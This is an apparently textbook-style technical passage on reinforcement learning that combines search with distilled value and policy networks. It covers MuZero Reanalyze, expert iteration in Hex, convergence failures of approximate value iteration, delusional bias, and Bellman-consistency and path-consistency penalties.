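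On 57 Atari games, with 200 million frames of play per game, Reanalyze reached a median score of 731%, where 0% is random play and 100% is human level. The best earlier method in the comparison reached 431%. The difference doesn't show how much the refreshed targets contributed, because Schrittwieser and colleagues compared Reanalyze with quite different algorithms and also changed other settings, such as using each stored position 20 times as often in training as ordinary MuZero does. *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (2021) later applied the same idea to training on recorded data alone. In that setting, the agent can recompute its estimates any number of times, but it never gets new rewards to test them against.

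### Expert iteration in Hex

Anthony and colleagues tested expert iteration on 9 × 9 Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with a chain of stones. Their first expert was a Monte Carlo tree search with no network. It ran 10,000 simulations per move and finished each simulated game with random moves.

Anthony and colleagues first trained two networks on 100,000 of the search's decisions, taking only one position from each game so that the examples would be independent. One network learned to predict the move the search chose, and the other learned the share of simulations that each move received. The two networks failed to predict the chosen move about equally often, 47.0% and 47.7% of the time. But the network trained on shares was stronger by 50 ± 13 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 57% of games. Anthony and colleagues attribute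 this to the shares reflecting how serious each mistake is. If the search divided its simulations almost evenly between two moves, training penalizes the network only slightly for confusing them.

After three more batches of 100,000 decisions, the network played about as well as the 10,000-simulation search it learned from, winning 87 of 162 games against it without looking ahead. The team then used the network to guide the search, and the guided version won 97% of games against the original. Evaluating the network halved the search's speed, but speed mattered far less than guidance. A plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56% of games against one with the usual number.

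The next experiment compared expert iteration with REINFORCE, a method that adjusts a network's move probabilities directly from game results without any search. Both started from the same network, and the team repeated the training five times. Expert iteration produced stronger networks sooner and improved steadily in every run. It did best when the team kept decisions from earlier rounds instead of starting each round with new data. Keeping all of them seemed slightly better than keeping only the latest 243,000, so in this experiment the benefit of more data outweighed any harm from outdated targets.

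These networks only suggested moves. To add value estimates, Anthony and colleagues needed results from well over 100,000 independent games. That was too many for the search to play, so they used games between copies of the network instead. The value estimates therefore described how a game would go if the network, a weaker player without search, finished it. Even so, a version trained on another 7.4 million search decisions with these estimates clearly beat a version trained for the same time without them.

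The final program played MoHex 1.0, an earlier champion with hand-built knowledge of Hex. With 10,000 simulations per move, it won 75.3% of games when MoHex had the same number and 59.3% when MoHex had 100,000. It also won 55.6% when MoHex had four seconds per move, more than six times as long as the new program took. An earlier version of the paper mistakenly named the opponent as MoHex 2.0, which is about 250 Elo points stronger than MoHex 1.0 on a larger board.

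A follow-up, *Policy Gradient Search* (Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues, 2019), did beat MoHex 2.0. It ran an AlphaZero-like loop in 9 × 9 Hex with three search methods. Small differences between the searches compounded over training, so the better search produced a much stronger network. The paper's own method, which adjusts a network during the search instead of building a tree, beat MoHex 2.0 375 games to 273. The program trained with the weakest search, which doesn't adapt its simulations beyond the first move, lost to MoHex 2.0 540 to 108.

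The follow-up also shows how much of the search the network had absorbed. At three points while training with their own method, the team measured how much stronger the network became with 800 simulations of Monte Carlo tree search.

| Stage of training | Advantage from search (Elo) | Approximate win rate against the network alone |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch 10 of 450 | 481 | 94% |
| Epoch 230 | 244 | 80% |
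| Epoch 450 | 171 | 73% |

The shrinking advantage fits the idea that distillation moves the results of search into the network. But part of the decline may come from the test itself. The players tried every opening move with both colours, and two perfect players would split those games evenly, so differences in strength become harder to see as both approach perfect play. Search still improved the moves at the end. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues likewise found that longer searches improved MuZero's play throughout training.

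Both Hex papers measured strength, which, as with TD-Gammon, leaves open how many contradictory choices remained.

### Repairing the three-item table

The items game is small enough that we can trace by hand how each value is corrected. In the original version, stopping earns 1, 2 or 3 points and swapping earns nothing. We again assume that the agent stores 4 as the value of holding each item.

Plaat and colleagues describe value iteration, a basic planning method that goes through every action in every state. A full backup replaces each item's value with the points for stopping or γ times the stored value of the next item, whichever is larger. With γ = 0.9, the table changes as follows.

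| Backups | A | B | C | Swapping at C, as computed in this backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | – |
| 1 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 3.24 | 3.24 | 3.24 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 2.916 | 2.916 | 3 | 2.916 |
| 4 | 2.62 | 2.7 | 3 | 2.62 |
| 5 | 2.43 | 2.7 | 3 | 2.36 |

In the first two backups, swapping looks better than stopping everywhere, so all three values fall together. In the third, swapping at C is worth 0.9 × 3.24 = 2.916, less than the 3 points for stopping, so the agent stops at C, which breaks the loop. The next two backups carry the 3 points back to B and then to A. After that, the values stay at 2.43 for A, 2.7 for B and 3 for C, which are correct.

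Searching further ahead makes each round more effective, because an exact two-step search is equivalent to two backups. If the agent stores its results after each round, all three values are 3.24 after the first round. In the second, going two steps past C gives 0.81 × 3.24 = 2.62, so stopping is better. A three-step search would show this in the first round, because 0.729 × 4 is already below 3.

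The repair takes longer when γ is close to 1. With MuZero's Atari setting of 0.997, stopping at C would first become the preferred choice on the 96th backup, or in the tenth round of an exact ten-step search.

With γ = 1 and no time limit, training never starts to correct the values, because a value of 4 in every state already satisfies the Bellman equation. Each backup writes 4 again. Even a thousand-step search doesn't help, since it ends at a stored 4. An n-step target like MuZero's wouldn't help either. Ten swaps earn no reward, and adding the search's estimate of 4 gives a target of 4, so the training error is zero.

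Something therefore has to tie the values to real outcomes. When γ was 0.9, the discount did this indirectly, by shrinking every value that no reward supported until stopping to take the points became the best option. Without a discount, something else has to do this, such as the results of finished games.

AlphaZero gets such results even when a game doesn't end on its own, because Silver and colleagues stopped overlong chess and shogi games and scored them as draws. Soemers and colleagues also used γ = 1, but only for games of finite length. Suppose we add a similar limit to the items game, so that an agent that hasn't stopped after 100 turns gets 0, and set each item's value to the result of a game that starts with that item.

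- In the first round, the agent trusts the 4s and swaps until time runs out. Every game ends with 0, so all three values become 0.
- In the second, stopping looks better than swapping everywhere. The results, and so the new values, are 1, 2 and 3.
- In the third, the agent swaps at A and B and stops at C. Every game ends with 3 points, so all three values become 3.

These values are correct when there is plenty of time left, but they create a tie at C, where stopping is worth 3 and the stored value for swapping to A is now also 3. If the agent breaks the tie by swapping, it goes round the loop until time runs out, and the next round of training sets every value back to 0. With a discount of γ = 0.9, the same procedure arrives at 2.43, 2.7 and 3, and there is no tie. Without a discount, the agent needs to know how many turns are left so that it can tell when another trip round the loop would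 lose it the 3 points. AlphaZero's network has similar information for chess and shogi, because its input includes the number of moves played so far.

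## When repeated distillation converges and when it fails

In the items game with γ = 0.9, five backups corrected a value table that wrongly contained all 4s. Repeated backups converge to the correct values in every finite problem with a discount below 1, if each state has its own table entry and every backup is exact. Real training loops usually break both conditions, and some also discard part of the search results.

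### Why backups shrink errors in a table

If no stored value is wrong by more than e, then after one backup no value is wrong by more than γe. A backup computes r + γV(s′) for each action and keeps the largest result. The reward is exact, so the only error comes from V(s′), and the discount cuts it to at most γe. Picking the largest result adds no error, because if every result is within γe of its correct value, the largest result is within γe of the largest correct value. Mathematicians call an operation that shrinks errors this way a contraction.

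In the items game, the largest error at the start is 4 − 2.43 = 1.57, at A. After one backup it is 3.6 − 2.43 = 1.17, which is below the limit of 0.9 × 1.57 = 1.41. With γ = 1, the argument only shows that errors don't grow, which is why the false 4s could survive.

An exact h-step search amounts to h backups, so it multiplies the largest error by at most γ^h. Ten steps leave at most 35% of the error when γ = 0.9, but up to 97% when γ = 0.997.

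An agent looking one step ahead will choose correctly in a state once the largest value error is less than half the gap in value between the best action and the next best. A finite problem has a smallest such gap, so enough exact backups will bring the error below half of it, at which point every choice is optimal and no harmful cycle remains.

### Leaving the search's values out of the target

Some training loops use search to choose actions but not to compute the value targets. The agent follows the search's choices for m steps, and the target is the sum of the discounted rewards plus γ^m times the old stored value of the state it reaches. We might expect a deeper search to make this target more accurate too, since it chooses better actions.

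In *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2019) prove that one round of this procedure can multiply the largest error by as much as γ^m + γ^h if the search looks at least two steps ahead. With γ = 0.9 and h = m = 2, this factor is 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62, so the largest error can grow by 62%.

The bound is tight, meaning that some problem actually reaches it. Efroni and colleagues construct one with four states. With these settings, it works as follows:

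- From the start, the agent can go up, which earns 1 point now and 1 point on every later step. The correct value of the start is therefore 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10.
- It can also go right, which earns 1.9 points now and nothing afterwards.
- The stored values are all 0, except that the state on the right has −10. Its correct value is 0, and the largest error in the table is 10.

A two-step search gives 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 points for going up. It also gives 1.9 for going right, because from there the agent can reach a fourth state with a stored value of 0. Suppose the agent breaks the tie by going right and then, in another tie, stays where it is. The target for the start is then 1.9 + 0.81 × (−10) = −6.2, which is 16.2 below the correct value.

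The search had already computed a value of 0 for the state on the right, but the target used the old −10. Efroni and colleagues fix this by ending the m steps with the value the search computed for that state. The target becomes 1.9 + 0.81 × 0 = 1.9, and the error is 8.1, or 0.81 times the original. In general, this brings the factor back to γ^h for any m. It takes little extra computation because the search produces these values anyway. The problem doesn't arise with a one-step search, which has no deeper results to discard.

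Training can still succeed after one bad round. In the next round of the four-state example, the upper state's stored value has risen to 1.9, so the search selects the upward move, and the largest error drops to 6.56. Efroni and colleagues say they haven't proved that the uncorrected method ever fails to converge, and it did converge in their noise-free tests.

Those tests used a grid world with γ = 0.97, one square worth 1 point and small random rewards everywhere else. For searches deeper than one step, the uncorrected method needed up to about ten times as many simulator calls as the corrected one. As the formula predicts, the gap narrowed with larger m, because γ^m shrinks towards zero.

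The team then added random errors of up to 0.3 to each round's values. Deeper search brought both methods closer to the best policy, and it helped the corrected one more, especially when m was small. Efroni and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the corrected method's policy can eventually fall short. If the search is exact and the evaluation errors are at most ε, the limit is

2γ^h ε / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ^h))

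For the grid, the formula gives about 650 points with a one-step search and 56 with a ten-step search. No two policies in that grid can differ by more than about 37 points, so neither figure rules out any policy. The formula shows why deeper search makes training less sensitive to noise, but the experiment is better evidence of how much it helps.

MuZero's targets for Atari resemble the corrected version because they end with the search's estimate. Reanalyze instead adds the network's estimate after five recorded rewards. With γ = 0.997, γ⁵ is 0.985, so the worst-case factor γ^m + γ^h exceeds 1 unless an exact search is more than about 1,400 steps deep. The theorem doesn't strictly cover Reanalyze, because the recorded rewards come from older policies. Still, Reanalyze's strong Atari scores show that a system can learn well even when its worst-case factor is above 1.

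### Why finished games avoid this problem

The theorem doesn't show a flaw in AlphaZero's targets. Efroni and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo Zero could be improved because it doesn't train on the values its search finds, but their example of growing error depends on targets that end with an old estimate. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero train on the results of finished games, so their targets contain no stored estimate. In the theorem, this means m is so large that the γ^m term disappears and the corrected and uncorrected methods become the same. Training on search values might still help by reducing noise.

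In its simplest form, repeated distillation is policy iteration, which alternates between computing the value of the current policy and using search to find a better one. This converges when the values are exact and stored in a table. If the search starts from the values of an actual policy, each new policy is at least as good as the last. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, search from arbitrary values has no such guarantee.

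In the items game, an agent that always stops has values of 1, 2 and 3 at A, B and C. If it looks one step ahead from those values, with γ = 0.9, it swaps at A (1.8 against 1), swaps at B (2.7 against 2) and stops at C, which is already the best policy. If it instead starts from a value of 4 everywhere, which no policy has, looking one step ahead produces the endless swap, which earns less than always stopping.

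AlphaZero's values fall somewhere in between, because the game results behind them are noisy and come from several versions of the policy. *On The Convergence Of Policy Iteration-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats AlphaZero as essentially policy iteration based on such results. It describes learning from a single simulated run of each policy as a known open problem, and proves that the process converges if the search looks far enough ahead.

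*Convergence of Monte Carlo Optimistic Policy Iteration* (2026) studies learning from complete returns when the agent doesn't update all states and actions equally often. It suggests that its convergence argument should extend to a sufficiently rich function approximator, because the approximation error would then disturb the process only by a limited amount. It leaves that extension to future work.

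### When states have to share a value

With function approximation, states share weights, so training may make some values accurate but not the ones the next decision needs. Young and Sutton (2020), in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, show that this can cause serious failures even in problems with five states, no randomness and targets taken from complete returns.

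The agent chooses left or right at the start and has no choices after that. The left route passes through L1 and L2 and always earns 0 points in total, while the right route passes through R1 and R2 and always earns 2. Rewards are not discounted. The value function has to give L1 and R2 the same value, and it also has to give R1 and L2 the same value.

Each round of training fits the values to the states on the agent's current route. The agent then looks one step ahead from the start and picks the route that scores higher. The three examples differ only in the order of the rewards.

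| Example | Rewards on the left | Rewards on the right | One-step search | Two-step search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0, −1, +1 | 0, −1, +3 | Alternates forever | Keeps its first route |
| Second | 0, +1, −1 | 0, +3, −1 | Keeps its first route | Alternates forever |
| Third | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +3 | Always ends up going left | Always ends up going left |

In the first example, an agent on the left route learns the correct values for the states it visits, 0 for L1 and 1 for L2. Because R1 shares L2's value, it also gets 1, so going right looks better. After the agent switches to the right route, training correctly sets R1 to 2 and R2 to 3. But L1 shares R2's value, so it also gets 3, and the agent goes back to the left.

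The second example has two stable outcomes. When the agent takes the left route, L1 is 0 and R1 takes L2's value of −1, so the agent stays on the left. When the agent takes the right route, R1 is 2 and L1 takes R2's value of −1, so the agent stays on the right.

In the third case, an agent that starts on the left route learns 0 for L1 and −1 for L2. Its estimate for R1 is therefore −1, so left looks better. An agent that starts on the right route learns 2 for R1 and 3 for R2. Its estimate for L1 is then 3, so left still looks better. Either way, the agent settles permanently on the left route, which is worse. Its values are correct in every state it visits, so a Bellman check on those states would reveal no error.

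Searching two steps ahead doesn't fix the third example. After training on the left route, the search gives 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 for left and 0 − 1 + 0 = −1 for right. After training on the right route, it gives 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 for left and 0 − 1 + 3 = 2 for right, so it goes left in both cases. A three-step search reaches the end of both routes and needs no stored values, so it finds the true totals, 0 for left and 2 for right, and goes right.

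A deeper search that still stops before the end can change one kind of failure into another. In the table, two-step search makes the first example stable and makes the second alternate.

Exploring both routes at random doesn't help in the third example either. The shared values become averages over the two routes, and going left is still valued exactly 1 point higher, however often the agent takes each route. The agent could learn the right choice if it tried both routes and had a separate value for each state.

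Young and Sutton tested three common learning algorithms on these problems, with 30 runs each. All three consistently settled on the worse route in the third example. Two of them represented the policy as adjustable probabilities, and in the first example these two settled on a mixture of left and right instead of alternating between them.

The team then trained small neural networks with DQN on versions of the problems in which every state had its own description. With four hidden units, the networks learned to perform well on all three problems, though very slowly on the third. With two hidden units, they couldn't represent every value separately. In the third problem, 23 of the 30 runs settled on the worse route, and the other seven went back and forth between routes with nearly equal estimates. In the second problem, every run eventually found the better route.

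These results suggest that a large enough network can avoid the trap in a small problem. Young and Sutton reply that networks often have ample capacity only because the test problems are small. An Atari game takes up 2 to 4 kilobytes, while the network playing it may take up more than 4,000. They expect agents in larger environments to have too little capacity to represent everything accurately. They also argue that a larger network may show similar effects because training never fits the values perfectly.

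The same conditions exist in AlphaZero, which trains on positions from its own games but also evaluates positions in its search that those games may rarely reach. Playing games to the end prevents the growing error in Efroni and colleagues' example, but not these failures, because Young and Sutton's targets are also complete returns. A lot therefore depends on how well the network distinguishes positions and whether the search goes deep enough to replace misleading estimates with real outcomes.

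### Values that no single policy can achieve

A backup is computed as if the agent will take the best action in the next state. But an agent that chooses actions directly from an approximate value function may be unable to take the best action in one state without choosing badly in another. Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier (2018), in *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration*, call the resulting error delusional bias. It occurs when a backed-up value depends on a combination of choices that no setting of the function's weights can produce.

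Their example has four states in a row and no discount. The agent starts in state 1 and can continue or stop. Continuing moves it to the next state, and continuing from state 4 ends the episode with 2 points. Stopping ends the episode with nothing, except in state 1, where it earns 0.3 points and has a 10% chance of taking the agent to state 4.

The value function has two weights, w₁ and w₂:

| State | Value of continuing | Value of stopping |
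|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8w₁ | w₂ |
| 2 | 0.8w₁ | 0 |
| 3 | −w₁ | 0 |
| 4 | −w₁ | w₂ |

The best plan is to continue every time and collect 2 points. But the agent prefers to continue in state 2 only if w₁ is positive, and in state 3 only if w₁ is negative, so no setting of the weights produces this plan. The best policy the agent can represent is to stop in state 1 and continue if it lands in state 4, which earns 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 points on average. Weights of −2 and 0.5 produce that policy.

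Lu and colleagues trained this value function with Q-learning, which moves each action value towards the reward plus the best stored value in the next state. When half of the agent's choices during training were exploratory, the weights settled at about −0.235 and 0.279. With these weights, continuing in state 4 has a value of 0.235 and stopping has a value of 0.279, so the agent stops there and earns only the 0.3 points from state 1.

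The updates conflict. A high value for continuing in state 3 requires a negative w₁. The backup for state 2 uses that high value and pushes 0.8w₁ up, which makes w₁ less negative and lowers the state 3 value that the backup used. Lu and colleagues show that if training skips such backups, Q-learning finds the best representable policy.

The effect can be severe even when good policies are available. Lu and colleagues also used a 4 × 4 grid with rewards in three corners, the largest being 10, and a linear value function with four random features. The standard methods produced policies that earned no reward in 9 of 10 trials. On a 5 × 5 grid with five features, they did so in all 10 trials. A corrected method found policies close to the best possible.

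The correction stores several possible values for each action, each with the weight settings that allow the choices behind it, and discards any combination of choices that no weights can produce. Lu and colleagues prove that this finds the best representable policy, but tracking so many combinations is impractical for large problems. *ConQUR* (Su, Ooi and colleagues, 2020) improved Q-learning on a variety of Atari games with an approximate version, which is evidence that the bias also affects ordinary deep networks.

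Lu and colleagues claim that more expressive networks, more data and more computation don't solve the problem. They argue that for any network of fixed size, there is some set of choices it can't make together. This is true if there are enough different states, but in a small problem a network can be large enough to represent every policy. Chess has far more positions than any network could treat independently, so it must have some conflicts of this kind. We can't tell from this argument how many of them affect play.

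Delusional bias also applies less directly to AlphaZero than to Q-learning. AlphaZero's value targets are results its search-guided player actually achieved, so they don't assume an impossible policy. Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues (2020), in *PC-PG*, say that learning from the current policy's own behaviour avoids delusional bias, and Su and colleagues note that it may not arise in policy iteration. The agent in Young and Sutton's third example also learns from its own behaviour, though, so avoiding delusional bias doesn't guarantee good choices.

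A related mismatch could appear if a distilled network plays without search. Its values describe games played with search, and the network may be unable to reproduce all the moves that search found. Training loops that bootstrap from search values are more exposed to this kind of mismatch than AlphaZero is, because search chooses the best action separately in each state it examines.

### How much lookahead is enough

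For linear value functions, a formula gives an amount of lookahead that keeps the stored values from growing without limit. *The Role of Lookahead and Approximate Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* (Winnicki, Lubars and colleagues, 2021) begins with an example in which the values do grow without limit. The agent can choose which of two states to be in next. State 1 gives a slightly higher reward, so the agent should always choose it. But the value function has a single weight, θ, and assigns θ to state 1 and 2θ to state 2.

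Suppose γ = 0.9 and θ = 10, so the stored values are 10 and 20. An agent that looks one step ahead chooses state 2. Even without the rewards, the one-step target for each state is 0.9 × 20 = 18. The best least-squares fit to these two targets is

θ = (1 × 18 + 2 × 18) / 5 = 10.8

Each round therefore raises θ by at least 8%, so the stored values grow without bound. Rewards never exceed 1 per step, so no correct value can exceed 10.

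The fit is what makes the errors grow. In this example, it can multiply the largest error in the targets by 1.2, and one step of discounting only reduces it by a factor of 0.9. Winnicki and colleagues call the fitting factor δ. They prove that the error stays bounded if the search depth h and the number of rollout steps m satisfy

m + h − 1 > log δ / log(1/γ)

Here, with γ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 1.73, so m + h − 1 must be at least 2. With γ = 0.997, it must be at least 61. Training usually takes a limited number of gradient steps instead of finding the best fit. For that case, Winnicki and colleagues' condition replaces δ with 2δ, which raises the minimum for γ = 0.9 from 2 to 9. Their condition also requires enough gradient steps of a suitable size.

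Longer rollouts and deeper search both help meet the condition, but they affect the agent's choice differently. With m = 2 and a one-step search, θ stops growing but stays positive, so the agent continues to choose state 2. With a two-step search, the agent includes each state's reward in the comparison before using any stored value, so it correctly chooses state 1.

The theorem limits the error but doesn't eliminate it, and the limit depends partly on how far the fitted values can be from a policy's true values in any state, visited or not. In Young and Sutton's third example, values that are perfect on one route are wrong by 3 points on the other, while the two routes differ by only 2 points, so a limit based on that error couldn't rule out the wrong choice. Winnicki and colleagues show that deeper search reduces the effect of such errors exponentially, but not the effect of mistakes in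 the search itself. They also say that more work is needed to connect their results to neural networks, which aren't linear.

Stronger guarantees need a function approximator that doesn't magnify errors. *On Reinforcement Learning for Turn-based Zero-sum Markov Games* (2020) analyses a loop that combines Monte Carlo tree search with nearest-neighbour learning, which estimates a state's value from similar states in the training data. With suitable settings, the expected largest error shrinks by a constant factor in every round. But if d numbers describe each state, the number of samples needed for an error of ε grows at least roughly as 1/ε^(2+d). At that rate, halving the error with ten numbers per state takes about 4,000 times as many samples.

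*Simultaneous AlphaZero* (2025) comes closer to current practice. It adapts AlphaZero to games where both players move at once, and trains the value function on the average payoff found at the root of each search. Its analysis treats each round as a fixed-depth backup followed by a fit, and its convergence bound depends on how good the fit is. The bound is on average error, because bounds on the largest error become too loose to be useful with sampling and fitting. Even if the average error is small, errors in rare states can be large, so contradictory choices could survive there.

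Distilling the search's moves into a policy network doesn't guarantee steady improvement either. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (2025) notes that methods that update the policy by supervised learning lose the guarantee that each round's policy is at least as good as the last. It also questions the common assumption that more accurate values lead to a better policy, and points out that existing error bounds with large constants don't rule out oscillation or convergence to a poor policy.

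## Adding a penalty for inconsistency

AlphaZero's values become consistent only as a by-product of better predictions. A more direct approach is to add to the loss a penalty that grows with the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation. The penalty can be computed without game results, so training can apply it even to situations the agent has only simulated.

However, either side of the equation can move to close the gap. In the items game with γ = 0.9, suppose the agent stores the correct values for B (2.7) and C (3), but 5 for A instead of 2.43. At C, swapping looks worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the agent swaps when it should stop and take 3 points. The swap from A to B fails the Bellman check, because 0.9 × 2.7 is 2.43, not 5. There are three ways to make it pass:

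- Lower A to 2.43. Swapping at C is then worth only 2.19, so the agent stops there.
- Raise B to 5.56. A is still wrong, the agent still swaps at C, and now B is wrong too.
- Move both. Following the gradient of the squared gap brings A down to 3.58 and B up to 3.98. Swapping at C still looks worth 3.22, so the agent keeps going round the loop.

Raising B's value makes the next check fail, because that value should be 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. But that check only helps if the training data include the swap from B to C and the agent knows the real rewards.

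### Three versions of the penalty

Farquhar, Baumli and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Consistent Models and Values*, tested penalties that correspond to these three repairs. Their agents learn a model of the environment, as MuZero does, and use it to generate imagined trajectories. The model predicts a series of states s₀, s₁, s₂, … and a reward r̂ for each step. At each imagined state, the penalty compares the value v̂(sₖ) with the target

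Tₖ = r̂(sₖ, aₖ) + γv̂(sₖ₊₁)

In the table below, fix(…) marks a quantity that training treats as a constant.

| Loss | Formula | What training can change |
|---|---|---|
| Residual | Σ (Tₖ − v̂(sₖ))² | Both sides: predicted rewards, predicted states and all the values |
| Direct | Σ (fix(Tₖ) − v̂(sₖ))² | The value of the earlier state, and the prediction of that state |
| Reverse | Σ (Tₖ − fix(v̂(sₖ)))² | The predicted reward, the predicted next state and its value |

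The three losses always have the same numerical value and differ only in how training can reduce it. In the example, the direct loss lowers A, the reverse loss raises B, and the residual loss moves both. The direct loss never changes the reward model, but it can also change the model's dynamics, because every imagined state after the first is a prediction.

The residual loss is zero if the model predicts no reward anywhere and every value is zero, whatever the real environment is like. The false 4s in the items game would also give zero loss if the model predicted 0.4 points for each swap, since any set of values is consistent with some set of rewards. Training on the residual loss can adjust predicted rewards and values together, so it can move towards such answers. Farquhar and colleagues therefore warn that self-consistency is "not all you need", and add the penalty to ordinary training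 on real experience.

### Results on random problems, Atari and Go

Farquhar and colleagues began with random problems that had 20 states, four actions and γ = 0.99, and repeated each experiment 30 times. They compared the three losses with Dyna, an older method that uses the direct loss but updates only the values. They then added the same updates to Muesli, an agent that learns a model like MuZero's but looks only one step ahead, and tested it on five Atari games and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, with five runs each.

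| Update | Random problems, estimating values | Random problems, choosing actions | Sokoban and five Atari games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyna | Faster than learning without a model | Below direct | Consistently worse than no penalty |
| Residual | No benefit | Competitive | Poor |
| Reverse | Harmful | Competitive | Helped in several, less reliably than direct |
| Direct | Faster than Dyna | Best final result | Learned faster in all but one |

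Farquhar and colleagues suspect that the residual loss did badly in the larger tasks because the model drifted towards trivially consistent answers. They were more surprised that Dyna failed. Updating only the values had worked before on Atari, but with models trained to reproduce what the agent observed. Models like MuZero's only have to predict rewards, values and policies, and they knew of no earlier attempt to use such a model this way.

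The direct loss doesn't seem to help mainly by correcting values. It worked about as well when it could change only the model as when it could change both the model and the values. It also helped an agent that didn't use its model to estimate values or improve its policy. The loss had improved the network's internal description of each state, which the agent's other predictions also use.

On the full set of 57 Atari games, with four runs each, the direct loss modestly improved the median score. In 9 × 9 Go, over five runs, it made the agent stronger against the program Pachi, both with and without tree search at test time. These are gains in learning speed and strength, but Farquhar and colleagues didn't count contradictory choices before and after adding the penalty, so we don't know how many it removed.

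They did test what happens when the model starts out wrong, by adding noise to the initial reward predictions in the small random problems and measuring how well each method learned the values. As the noise increased, the benefit of the self-consistency update shrank faster than Dyna's. Wrong rewards can only distort the values in Dyna, whereas in self-consistency training they also distort the dynamics model, which further distorts the values.

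When the values started out wrong instead, self-consistency training had a slight advantage, but the confidence intervals overlapped. Farquhar and colleagues caution that some starting values could produce errors that reinforce themselves. Performance fell when the imagined trajectories were longer than about five steps, the same length over which ordinary training compared the model with real experience.

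### Low Bellman error with wrong values

Lowering the Bellman error with a penalty may not make the values more accurate. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) studies this for a fixed policy. As with the false 4s, errors that neighbouring values share largely cancel in the Bellman error. If γ = 0.99 and every stored value is 100 too high, the Bellman error is only 100 − 99 = 1. If each value is instead too high or too low by 1, at random, the Bellman error still averages 1 in size, although the value error is a hundred times smaller. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, with this discount, an average Bellman error of 1 is compatible with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

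A small value error can harm the agent's choices more than a large one. Adding 100 to the value of every state doesn't change how next states compare, but random errors of 1 can reverse the comparison between any two states whose values are less than 2 apart. A uniform error matters when the agent has the option to stop, because continuing leads to a state with an inflated value and stopping doesn't.

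Missing data remove even the loose connection between the two errors. Suppose an agent's records include swaps from A to B and from B to C, but nothing that happened at C. Values of 8.1 for A, 9 for B and 10 for C fit both swaps exactly, so the Bellman error on the data is zero, even though the correct values are 2.43, 2.7 and 3. Training that minimizes the Bellman error would not correct these values, and could have produced them by raising a correct value for C to match an inflated value for B.

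Fujimoto and colleagues found the same problem in simulated robot control. They recorded data from trained policies for five robot bodies, adding increasing amounts of random noise to the actions. They compared two methods. Bellman residual minimization adjusted both sides of the equation, like the residual loss, while fitted Q-evaluation held the next state's value fixed during each update, like the direct loss.

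With the humanoid robot and the noisiest data, residual minimization reached a mean squared Bellman error of 0.07, but its values were wrong by 63% of the average true value. Fitted Q-evaluation had a Bellman error of 484 and a value error of 10%. In all 25 combinations of robot and noise level, it had a higher Bellman error and a lower value error than residual minimization. The environments in these tests had no randomness. Adding it would probably have made residual minimization do worse.

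The Bellman error is more useful when the data come from the policy being evaluated. In that case, residual minimization gave fairly accurate values, and among value functions trained by the same method, lower Bellman error went with lower value error. The Bellman error is therefore a reasonable way to monitor one training run on the agent's own behaviour, but a poor way to compare different training methods. *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control* (2026) describes a similar condition for finding good policies, where the Bellman error can be a poor guide unless the data match the states that an optimal policy would visit.

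Hidden information adds another difficulty. *Commit to the Bit* (2026) cites a proof by Sutton and Barto that two environments can produce identical observations and rewards yet have different Bellman errors for the same value function. The values that minimize the error can also differ, so the agent could not work out which ones to choose, however much data it had.

### Path consistency in AlphaZero

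Board games allow a simpler penalty. If the only reward comes at the end, the correct value stays the same along any line of perfect play, as long as we always measure it from the same player's side. Zhao, Tu and Xu (2022), in *Efficient Learning for AlphaZero via Path Consistency*, call this path consistency and add it to AlphaZero's loss:

L = L(AlphaZero) + λ(v − v̄)²

Here v is the network's value for a position, and v̄ is the average value of nearby positions on the estimated best path. The path includes moves from the recorded game and the continuation the search found. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

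On a 13 × 13 Hex board, the resulting program, PCZero, won 94.1% of its games against MoHex 2.0, compared with 84.3% for AlphaZero. PCZero trained on 900,000 games of self-play. Zhao and colleagues also report improvements in Othello and Gomoku. PCZero fitted the results of its training games less closely than AlphaZero did, but its predictions were much better on test positions. Giving more weight to AlphaZero's existing value loss didn't have the same effect.

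Zhao and colleagues also measured path inconsistency in ordinary AlphaZero, which has no penalty for it, and found that it fell during training, including on test positions. This is direct evidence that expert iteration makes values agree better as a by-product. But the evidence covers only agreement between positions on the same estimated best path, and PCZero's gains indicate that ordinary training had left room for improvement.

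Path consistency also has degenerate solutions. Adding the same number to every value on a path doesn't change the penalty, and a network that gave every position the same value would have no penalty. AlphaZero's loss rules these solutions out because it trains the network's values to match game results.

Mistakes in real games are a harder problem. Suppose a player has a won position for two moves, blunders, and then has a lost position for two moves. The correct values are +1, +1, −1 and −1, but the penalty pulls all four towards their average, 0. Training on well-played games reduces this problem, but the agent doesn't play well early in training.

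In *Generalized Weighted Path Consistency for Mastering Atari Games* (2023), the same team extended the method to games with rewards along the way. In these games, the reward collected so far plus the value of the current state should stay constant. The team gave later states less weight in the average because they are more likely to have left the best path.

They tested this on 26 Atari games with about two hours of play per game, starting from EfficientZero, a version of MuZero that needs less data. With equal computing power, their program averaged 198% of human performance and EfficientZero 121%. The original EfficientZero had reached 194% with four times as many searches. Without the weighting, path consistency averaged only 138%, so most of the gain depended on limiting the influence of unreliable states.

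The average doesn't show how much results varied between games. The weighted program beat EfficientZero in 19 of the 26 games, but both scored zero on Freeway. The team suspects that path consistency makes the agent settle too quickly in games that need a lot of exploration. They also set different penalty strengths for different games, partly according to how well MuZero had done with far more data, which someone facing a new task wouldn't know.

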